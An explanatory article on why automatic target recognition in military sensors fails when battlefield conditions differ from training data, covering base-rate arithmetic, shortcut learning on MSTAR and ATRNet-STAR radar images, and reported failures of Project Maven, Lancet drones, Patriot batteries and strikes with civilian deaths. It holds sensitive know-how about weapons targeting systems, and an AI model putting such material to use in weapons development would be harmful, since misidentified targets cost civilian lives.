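# Why automatic target recognition fails when war differs from its training data

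## What does automatic target recognition do, and what is a distribution shift?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds military objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes, such as tank, truck, or a particular model of tank. Its main attraction is speed. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, reports that observers find targets in roughly a tenth of the time when they use such software. He distinguishes aided recognition, where the software marks up the image and a person decides, from fully automatic recognition, where nobody checks the label, as in the last seconds of a missile's flight. The software can be much the same in both, but in aided recognition a person can catch its mistakes.

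### From sensor to label

The software takes an image from a sensor, reduces noise and picks out regions that might hold a target. It then extracts features from each region and compares them with what it has stored or learned about known targets. In radar systems, the early steps are called prescreening and discrimination. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces these names to a 1993 design from Lincoln Laboratory in the United States. Prescreening discards ground that obviously holds no target. Discrimination then removes false alarms caused by clutter, which is everything in the image other than the target and its shadow. Only the remaining regions are classified, so the later stages cannot recover a target that was discarded earlier.

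Neural networks now do most automatic target recognition. Some draw a box around each object and label it in one pass. Others only label a chip, which is a small image cut out around a single object. In both cases the trained model, called the recogniser, outputs a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score may not be lower when the label is wrong.

How much a label tells its user depends on how fine it is. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations*, set out the four levels that the US Army's night-vision laboratory uses:

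| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something here may be of military interest and deserves a closer look | A warm spot at a treeline |
| Classification | The broad class of the object | Tracked vehicle, not wheeled |
| Recognition | The type within that class | Tank, not personnel carrier |
| Identification | The exact model | T-80, not M1A2 |

The levels nest: a T-72 is a tank, and a tank is a tracked vehicle. Each one is harder than the one above it. Software that calls a T-72 a T-80 has failed at identification and succeeded at recognition, so an accuracy figure means little until one knows the level and the number of classes. (Machine-learning papers muddy this by using "classification" for assigning any label at all, down to the exact model.)

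No level establishes which side a vehicle is on. The Army's older definitions, from about 1992, included allegiance in identification. Self and colleagues were right to drop that, because both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s.

### What the three kinds of sensor record

A visible-light camera records the light that objects reflect. Its images show colour, texture, outline and cast shadow, all of which change with paint, mud, foliage, netting and the position of the sun. At night it records little. Its great advantage is plentiful data, since developers can start from models already trained on huge numbers of everyday photographs. These models are less useful for other sensors. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) warn in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, that features learned from colour photographs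 may match thermal images poorly.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, which depends mostly on how warm the surface is. They work in darkness, and a running engine or a recently fired gun stands out. According to Ratches, a vehicle's thermal signature changes with the time of day, the season, rain, and whether the vehicle is parked, moving or firing. Even an untouched tank can give quite different images at noon and at midnight.

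Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from an aircraft or satellite and builds an image of the ground from the echoes it collects along its flight path. It works at night and in nearly all weather. Although the image looks like a black-and-white photograph, its bright points mark corners, edges and plates that reflect the pulse back towards the antenna, while a smooth surface tilted away can be almost black. Interference between echoes covers the image in a grain called speckle, and the tops of tall objects appear to lean towards the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in viewing angle can change which points of a vehicle dominate its image. Measured radar images are also expensive to collect and need experts to label them, so collections tend to be small.

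### Training, testing and distribution shift

To build a recogniser, a developer collects images whose true labels are known and divides them into a training set and a test set. The developer adjusts the model on the training set until its labels match the true ones. The score that people quote comes from the test set, which is not used in training.

Write x for an image and y for its true label. P_train(x, y) is then the probability of meeting a given pair of image and label in the collection from which the developer drew the training images, and P_use(x, y) is the same thing for the place where the system will work. Learning theory normally assumes that the two are equal, an assumption that, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes, rarely holds in practice. A distribution shift is any difference between them:

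P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

When training and test images come from the same collection, the test score estimates performance under P_train, possibly very well. That estimate applies to P_use only to the extent that the two distributions agree.

Militaries have particular trouble matching training data to conditions in the field. The possible targets, poses, backgrounds, seasons and weather are endless, so somebody has to choose a sample, and Ratches describes a continuing dispute over that choice between the government's evaluators and the companies that build the software. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that small datasets, which are normal in military work, make a mismatch more likely.

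The distribution is the product of two factors, P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y) is how often each class appears and P(x | y) is what members of that class look like. Either factor can change, and war can also add classes that were not in the training set.

Known classes of target can look different in war than they did in training. A recogniser trained on images of clean T-72s on a summer range may have to identify T-72s under snow, with logs and cage armour on the hull. Statisticians call the textbook form of this problem covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

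Accuracy can fall even when the correct labels have not changed. One reason is that training only constrains the model's answers for images like those in the training set. On other images the model extrapolates, and training never penalised it for doing so badly. The model may also have learned a shortcut, a cue such as the background that separated the classes in the training data but is not part of the vehicle. Accuracy also falls when haze or distance removes the detail that tells two vehicles apart, and then even the best possible recogniser would make mistakes. More varied training data can help with extrapolation and shortcuts, but it cannot restore missing detail.

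A distribution shift can change how often known classes appear, even when every vehicle looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 other objects, it raises 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are right. The same detector might then search countryside where one object in 500 is a tank and the rest are cars, tractors, sheds and boulders. Among 50,000 objects there, it finds 95 of the 100 tanks but raises 499 false alarms, so only about 16% of its alarms are right.

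The detector has not become worse in any way. It still finds 95% of tanks and still flags 1% of everything else. With π for the share of tanks among all objects, Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

share of alarms that are right = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If one object in 500 is a tank, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.19% of other objects for even half its alarms to be right, a fivefold improvement.

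If the new frequencies are known, one can correct the model's probability for each class by multiplying it by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this the prior probability adjuster. An object that scored 0.99 as a tank under the half-and-half mix drops to about 0.17 under the new one, and only a score above 0.998 would make it more likely a tank than not. The correction requires scores that behave as true probabilities, and someone must already know how common tanks are in the area, which is what the flight is meant to find out. A stricter threshold also misses more tanks. People accept some missed tanks because false alarms cause problems too. Ratches says that crews who get too many will switch the system off, and that a crew that fires at a false target gives away its position.

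Some distribution shifts introduce **new classes**, such as an enemy vehicle or a farmer's combine harvester that was not in the training set. A closed-set recogniser can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so it must give the harvester a military label. Reweighting those classes doesn't help, because none of them is correct. A new object that closely resembles a known class, such as a new tank on an old tank's chassis, is generally harder to identify as new than one that looks completely different.

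In the field, these kinds of distribution shift occur together. A unit that moves from a training area to a winter front may meet snow-covered tanks, far more civilian traffic and an unfamiliar armoured car in the same afternoon.

### Operating conditions, and how testers keep score

Radar engineers had terms for part of this problem well before neural networks became the dominant method. Under standard operating conditions, the test images are taken in conditions close to those of the training images. Under extended operating conditions, testers deliberately change something, such as the angle, the scene, the vehicle variant or the sensor. The second term goes back to MSTAR, a US military research programme of the 1990s. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) listed conditions meant to reflect real battlefields, including changes in viewing angle, turned turrets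 and other moving parts, different fittings, partial concealment, and differences between individual vehicles of one type.

They placed their own hopes in software that computes, on demand, what a target should look like in the situation at hand. They argued that systems that match against measured examples cope only with the situations in their reference collection. The programme's public images nevertheless later became the standard benchmark for neural networks, which learn from examples.

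The usual MSTAR test under standard conditions has ten vehicle types. The training images come from a depression angle of 17° (the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points at the ground) and the test images from 15°. This is a small change, and most of the public images come from a single grassy site. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a current network for this test, and it scored 99.1%.

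He then ran the same type of network on a harder collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, which Liu, Li and colleagues built at China's National University of Defense Technology and described in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). He trained the network on images from sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested it on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Forty classes are harder to tell apart than ten, but the network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes, so the number of classes does not explain the fall.

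Tests of this sort mainly measure how well a recogniser handles changes in appearance. Every ATRNet-STAR chip contains a vehicle, so a test that covers only vehicle type cannot measure how often a system would raise an alarm over empty ground. A recogniser can pass both standard and extended tests and still overwhelm its operator with false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be misleading when targets are rare. The tank detector above is 97% accurate when half the objects are tanks. When one in 500 is a tank, its accuracy rises to 99%, even though most of its alarms are now false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate in the second case.

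The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags, which is 1% in the example. Nobody can count the non-targets in open terrain, so field testers often measure false alarms per square kilometre for airborne sensors, or per square degree of view for ground sensors.

For systems that draw boxes, the common measure is mAP50, the mean average precision at 50% overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. This is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size still passes when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Averaging precision over the levels of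 recall gives one figure per class, and mAP50 is the mean of these figures over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Because mAP50 includes precision, it depends on how common targets are in the test images, just as the tank detector's alarms did. It also averages over many thresholds, while a fielded system uses one. Developers normally set that threshold using images they already have, based on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. After a distribution shift, the same threshold can produce a very different number of false alarms.

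## What failures have been documented in trials and in war?

One of the plainest failures happened in a US Air Force trial, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in public in 2021. An experimental recogniser had to find surface-to-surface missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report on his remarks, it did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The recogniser then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was right about 25% of the time. Its own confidence was about 90%. (That figure describes the software's confidence in its answers, not what its operators believed.)

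Simpson blamed the training data, and there is little reason to doubt him. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show how much each contributed, although a change of angle alone can greatly reduce accuracy. The report also doesn't specify how the testers counted a right answer, which matters when several missiles are in view. Suppose the software handles each missile correctly 71% of the time, independently of the others. If an image contains four missiles and passes only when all four answers are right, the score is 0.71⁴, or about 25%. If each missile is scored separately, the same software scores 71%.

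Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the report, attributes this kind of brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Driverless-car developers can fill such a gap by filming more streets, but the Air Force cannot easily collect more data on Chinese or Russian missiles.

### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Its recognisers now feed Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that every US combatant command uses. Much of the public evidence on its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. She discussed her findings in an interview with The Wire China, and two reviews of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, report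 more of them. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early accuracy figure. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent item, repeats numbers from an earlier Bloomberg article that compare the system with people.

| Setting | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, one week into combat trials | Accuracy on people, vehicles and building types in drone video | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
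| Somalia, early use | Share of detections that were correct | Under half | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | Success rate | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Accuracy | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Figures from 2024 | Correctly identifying a tank | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | York |

The first two rows come from different theatres and may measure different things, so they may not contradict each other. For example, if software finds 80 of the 100 people and vehicles in a video but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the objects, and 100 of its 180 boxes (56%) are wrong.

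Manson's description of the first weeks in Somalia fits that pattern. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software was picking up everything. It also processed each video frame separately, so the box marking an object would flicker on and off as the software found the object in one frame and missed it in the next. The operators disconnected it, as Ratches warned crews would when false alarms accumulate. After the project sent someone to help them tune it, they tried it again, and during a live raid it found a person in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

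The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is one of the clearest cases of distribution shift in the public record. According to Manson, the objects were different, and the background was largely green instead of the dusty yellow ground in the earlier footage. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because the two figures may not cover the same classes.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the recognisers failed on tanks and on objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain their models. Detection scores then recovered. By May, Kraus writes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets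 to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day.

That recovery is the best available evidence about the cause, because new training images would not have helped if the satellite images had lacked the detail needed to recognise a tank. But satellite coverage also improved and the snow melted during the same months, so retraining probably does not explain all of the recovery.

The 2024 comparison with soldiers is hard to interpret. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg article, attributes the 84% to human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It describes the task as identifying "objects", while York describes it as identifying tanks, so the two may refer to different levels of recognition. Neither summary gives a false alarm rate or the soldiers' score in snow. If snow also cut the soldiers' score sharply, some of Maven's fall to 30% would be due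 to snow hiding detail rather than a shortage of snowy training images.

Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had no human baseline for a long time, and that they thought such comparisons unfair anyway, because software can search far more ground than people can and leave the checking to a person. Searching more ground can make up for a lower detection rate. Software that finds 60% of tanks needs to search only 1.4 times as much ground to find as many as analysts who find 84%, and software that finds 30% needs to search 2.8 times as much. But this calculation leaves out false alarms, each of which takes up the time of the person who checks it.

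Manson later reported, in 2026, that the Pentagon had begun collecting a very large set of images of Chinese vessels in 2023. In 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a recogniser that could pick out a Chinese destroyer. Manson gave no accuracy figure for it but told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want. Something as simple as a splash of seawater on the lens can make the software on a single-camera drone boat lose the ship it is following.

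Manson was blunter in a March 2026 interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, saying that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones" (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). But she mostly attributed this to late software, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the technology to many kinds of drone. A programme can disappoint for those reasons even if its recogniser is sound.

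*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers at the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, though it still worked. Because they were in regular contact with its developers, they could have it improved quickly. Such a repair depends on someone knowing the right answer, which is easier in an exercise than over enemy territory.

### Drones that lose their target

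Most of the "AI" on attack drones in Ukraine does a narrower job than Maven. An operator picks out a target on the screen, the drone stores its image, and software keeps the drone pointed at the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) calls this machine vision and notes that these drones could not distinguish targets by themselves.

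The Institute's most striking example is the Lancet-3, a Russian drone that dives into its target and explodes. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute connects this with reported glitches in the drone's automatic lock-on mode. That explanation is plausible, but the video alone cannot confirm it. The tracking software may have jumped to a similar-looking part of the image, or the operator may have steered badly. Western experts were already questioning how much of the Lancet's flight was automatic. Even if the software was at fault, it may have failed at following the vehicle from frame to frame, which can be done without identifying what the object is.

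One Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms in 2024. Another, after almost two years of testing, told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly long distances, but on small quadcopters at the front it had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. The camera alone may explain much of the recognition problem, because a seven-metre vehicle at 500 metres covers about three pixels in an image 640 pixels wide that spans 120°.

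Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot affect these drones, and a person identifies the targets. That choice is better evidence of how commanders rated machine vision than any single video.

The Institute was describing the situation in June 2025, which was already changing. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a new type that reportedly finds, classifies and selects its own targets with no operator to approve the strike. If those reports are right, no human can catch a recogniser's mistake before such a drone strikes. It was unclear how often the recogniser makes mistakes. Manson's 2026 remarks are consistent with the Ukrainian complaints, but they concern American drones, so they do not show how reliable the newer Russian ones are.

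### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Accuracy figures don't show what happens to people on the ground. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to measure this in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the periods before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at a base that US special forces used there. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after, according to a summary in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

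The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with reports of civilian casualties also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Whether Maven caused any of this cannot be established from these figures. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had until then required a standard of near certainty, and looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software. Maven's arrival date also doesn't reliably indicate when it was used, since the operators in Somalia at first disconnected it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and the article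 itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, although its supporters had said it would. The change in the rules also weakens this finding, because it could hide a small benefit as easily as a small harm.

The article also describes one strike in which Maven's role is better known. In October 2019, during the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, and the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the recogniser had still done its job correctly, because there was a vehicle on the road and a recogniser cannot identify who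 is inside one.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard navy base and had once been inside its perimeter, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

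US Central Command completed an inquiry in April but had not published it by late October, so its findings are known only through people who spoke to Bloomberg. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a pseudonymous repost of a news summary, gives the central part of their account. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility was a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool not linked to the official database the military uses to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached the commanders.

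Bloomberg's fuller report followed in September. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), lists outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts, including deep cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians. Its headline goes well beyond the article, which describes AI as one of several contributing factors.

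None of these accounts attributes the strike to a recogniser that misread an image. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but Maven Smart System does much more than recognise objects in images. It takes in about 179 data feeds, according to Manson, and it also uses language models to speed up the handling of targets. A recommendation can rest on an old database entry without any recogniser having examined a picture of the building. In that case, "excessive trust in AI" could mean that people accepted the platform's output without checking the record behind it.

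Minab resembles a distribution shift in one respect, because the world had changed since the stored data was last updated. But retraining a recogniser does not fix an outdated target list, which somebody has to correct entry by entry.

The role of AI in the strike remains unresolved. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, but this is not a finding of the inquiry. As of September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Central Command had nevertheless tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to include verifying intelligence.

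### Patriot in 2003

Investigators explained some older failures, which involved no machine learning, much more fully. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer classified radar tracks using engineers' rules about features such as speed and flight path. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported in 2004 that the rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they were meant to cover missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. It also cited the battery's poor communications, the crew's training and a probable fault in the equipment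 that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. A system that mistook one in 4,000 of those flights for a missile would raise about ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles. The tank detector in open countryside had the same problem, but here each false alarm would be an aircraft with a crew.

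### Why the public record is thin

Nothing comparable to the Patriot inquiries is public for Maven or the Lancet, and secrecy is the obvious reason. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Probasco, who watched soldiers and developers work on the system, left out its technical details because the military still uses it. Manson's hundreds of interviews supply some of the missing information, but Kraus wonders whether her sources sometimes gave her a selective view.

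Many of the available numbers also come from people with a stake in them. The 80% figure for Maven dates from its first weeks in the field, when the project badly needed supporters. When the Pentagon later wanted to put Maven's ship recognisers on commercial drones, the manufacturers said their own software was good enough, although Manson understands that they had trained it on less data. The complaints from Ukraine also come from companies that compete for contracts. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests to check them.

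Combat footage shows what the weapon hit but very little of what led up to it. To attribute a miss to distribution shift, an investigator needs the image that the recogniser received, the label and score it produced, a description of its training data and a record of what the operator did next. The Lancet video provides only part of the image. Armed forces also choose which videos to release, so the number of failures on film does not indicate how often they happen.

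Some of the missing records may well exist. People in the programme told Manson that Maven Smart System tags every piece of data, which would let an investigator reconstruct a decision. Those records would have to cover the people as well as the software. One officer described to her how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that in September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under human control. When an officer approves targets at that pace, a wrong label or a skipped check can lead to the same strike, and an outside observer can't tell which caused it.

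## Does a high benchmark score show that the network recognises the vehicle?

Outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind Maven's accuracy figures, but they can rerun the standard test on the public MSTAR radar images. Modern networks score about 99% on it. The same kind of network still gets about three-quarters of the images right when it is trained and tested on copies with the vehicle blanked out. A high score therefore shows that a network can tell the classes in that collection apart, but not whether it uses the vehicle or the ground around it to do so.

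### Shortcut learning

Training rewards right answers on the training images, whatever cue produces them. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues called the result shortcut learning, in which a network relies on the easiest cue available, which is often not the one its developers intended.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Suppose a developer has a hundred pictures of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow, taken from every side. A network trained on them may well classify any vehicle on gravel as a tank. Another thousand pictures of the same two scenes would not help, because the collection would still have no tanks on meadows or trucks on gravel.

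Each image has a vehicle part v and a background part b. In training, the background is a usable cue for the label y if seeing it changes the odds of each label, so that P_train(y | b) differs from P_train(y). The cue becomes harmful if P_use(y | b) differs from P_train(y | b). A test set from the same collection cannot show this problem, because its tanks also stand on gravel and a network that relies on the gravel still gives the right answer.

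Background can be useful evidence. A large object surrounded by open sea is probably a ship, even in wartime. Problems arise when a vehicle is associated with a background only because of where someone happened to park it.

### How researchers found the leak in MSTAR

The usual MSTAR test has ten vehicle types: two tanks, four other armoured vehicles that carry troops or scouts, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

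The vehicle fills only about a tenth of each image, and the rest is shadow and ground. An image, or chip, is typically 128 pixels on a side, and *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) puts the vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels. According to Peng and colleagues, all the images of one vehicle type often share the same background. The sites were all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of vegetation affect its radar echo, so two patches of grass can look quite different in a radar image.

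Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, were the first to document the consequence. According to Shaya, they showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images had in common, and they warned against assuming that the scores would hold in real conditions. They also used a British collection from the company QinetiQ, whose images were less tidy, with vehicles off centre and shadows without sharp edges. They did this work years before deep networks took over the field, so the leak is a property of the data, and almost any method that learns from the data is likely to exploit it.

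Later researchers tested how much neural networks relied on background clutter. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing took a network that scored 97.6% and produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced its answers. For six of the ten vehicle types, the heatmaps highlighted the clutter. In the same year, F. Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui trained a network on clutter alone, without vehicle or shadow, and it scored over 40%, where guessing would give 10%.

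In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole image chips, then blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy was 98% with everything visible, 65% with the shadow hidden, 33% with the background clutter (grass) hidden and 27% with the vehicle hidden. Hiding the clutter therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle.

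The averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network identified the BTR-70, an armoured troop carrier, in 70% of images that showed only its clutter and in 6% of images that showed only the vehicle. It identified the anti-aircraft gun in 99% of images that showed only the vehicle. It identified the truck in 97% of images that showed only clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may label images "truck" by default when its classification is uncertain, which would produce the same figure even if it had learned nothing about the truck's clutter.

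There are two good objections to treating these results as proof of a background shortcut. First, a black patch is unfamiliar to a network that never saw one in training, so some of the loss may come from the patch rather than the missing information. Second, some of the "clutter" may carry information about the vehicle, because radar pulses can bounce between the hull and the ground before they return, and those late echoes land outside the vehicle's outline in the image.

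*SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* explains that such doubts about MSTAR prompted a group at Cranfield University in Britain to build a new collection from scale models. Belloni and colleagues used different laboratory backgrounds for the training and test images. Their network scored 92% on the collection's three vehicles, compared with 98% on MSTAR's ten.

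### What remains when the vehicle is removed

Shaya's study addresses both objections. He trained a separate network for each kind of input, so any network tested on images with blank patches had also been trained on such images. Every network was a ConvNeXt-Small, a modern type, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and he averaged each result over three training runs.

He drew a square around every vehicle. One set of networks received the whole chip, another received only the part inside the square, and a third received only the part outside it. The square was the same size for every chip in a collection, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. He also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. If he had used the whole chip, a very bright vehicle would have darkened the ground around it, leaving a trace even after the vehicle was masked out.

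| Test | Whole chip | Vehicle square only | Background only | Position of square only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 74.9% | Not applicable | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the two training scenes | 96.8% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

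The vehicle alone is enough for a high score on MSTAR, but a network can also score well without seeing it. The network scored 74.9% when a blank square 64 pixels wide covered the centre of the chip. It still scored 73.3% with a 96-pixel square, which left only a 16-pixel frame around the edge. Stray echoes from the vehicle should be weaker that far out, so accuracy should have dropped much further if the network relied mainly on them. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch showed the same effect, scoring 61.8% with the larger square.

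ATRNet-STAR was supposed to be better protected. Its 40 civilian types (cars, buses, vans, trucks and a few special vehicles) appear in several scenes and away from the centre of the chip. (Liu and colleagues give its size as 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems.) Placing vehicles off-centre creates another possible leak, because the position of the blank square might indicate the vehicle type. Shaya tested this by training networks only on the outline of the square. They reached 5.2%, about twice the rate of guessing, so position can explain only a small part of the 63.3%.

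Knowing a chip's kind of scene would not explain this accuracy either. Two of the five scenes contain only 11 vehicle types. If the types within each scene are equally common, someone who knew the scene and guessed among its types would be right about 3% of the time. The network must be using much more specific information, perhaps the particular spot where each vehicle stood. The standard test makes this easy because it assigns chips to training and test sets at random. Shaya notes that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both sets.

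In new scenes, the background lowers the network's accuracy. Cropping the images to the square raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8% without any change to the network, and it helped in the factory, urban and woodland scenes. The cropped result is close to the best published accuracy for networks using this kind of image, 33.6%. The accuracy of the background-only networks fell from 75.6% in the scenes they had trained on to 6.9% in the new ones, barely above the accuracy obtained from the square's position alone.

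But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points that whole-chip accuracy lost between the old scenes and the new. Networks that saw only the square still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some ground remained in the square, since a typical vehicle's box fills less than a third of it. The vehicle's own image may also change with the ground under it and the objects beside it. Shaya's experiment does not separate these causes.

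If a network trained only on the backgrounds of MSTAR chips can classify the targets, the background must contain a cue that networks can learn. That doesn't prove that a network trained on whole chips uses the cue, particularly when the vehicle alone would have been enough.

Peng and colleagues trained six networks on MSTAR in the ordinary way, then replaced the clutter in the test images with other real clutter recorded by the same radar, leaving the pixels of the vehicle and its shadow unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 48 and 73 points. Cutting and pasting can leave visible seams, which may account for part of the loss, but a network that relied mainly on the vehicle should not have lost so much.

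### Dividing the credit between vehicle and background

Subtracting accuracies doesn't clearly show how much of a score comes from the vehicle and how much from the background, because much of the information is in both. The shared information is counted towards whichever is added first. On MSTAR, adding the background to the vehicle raises accuracy by only 0.6 points, but starting with neither and adding the background raises it from 10% to 74.9%.

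The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team, averages over every order in which the members could join. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied it to the vehicle, shadow and clutter in MSTAR chips. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the result when only the parts in S are visible. The credit due to part i is

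φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

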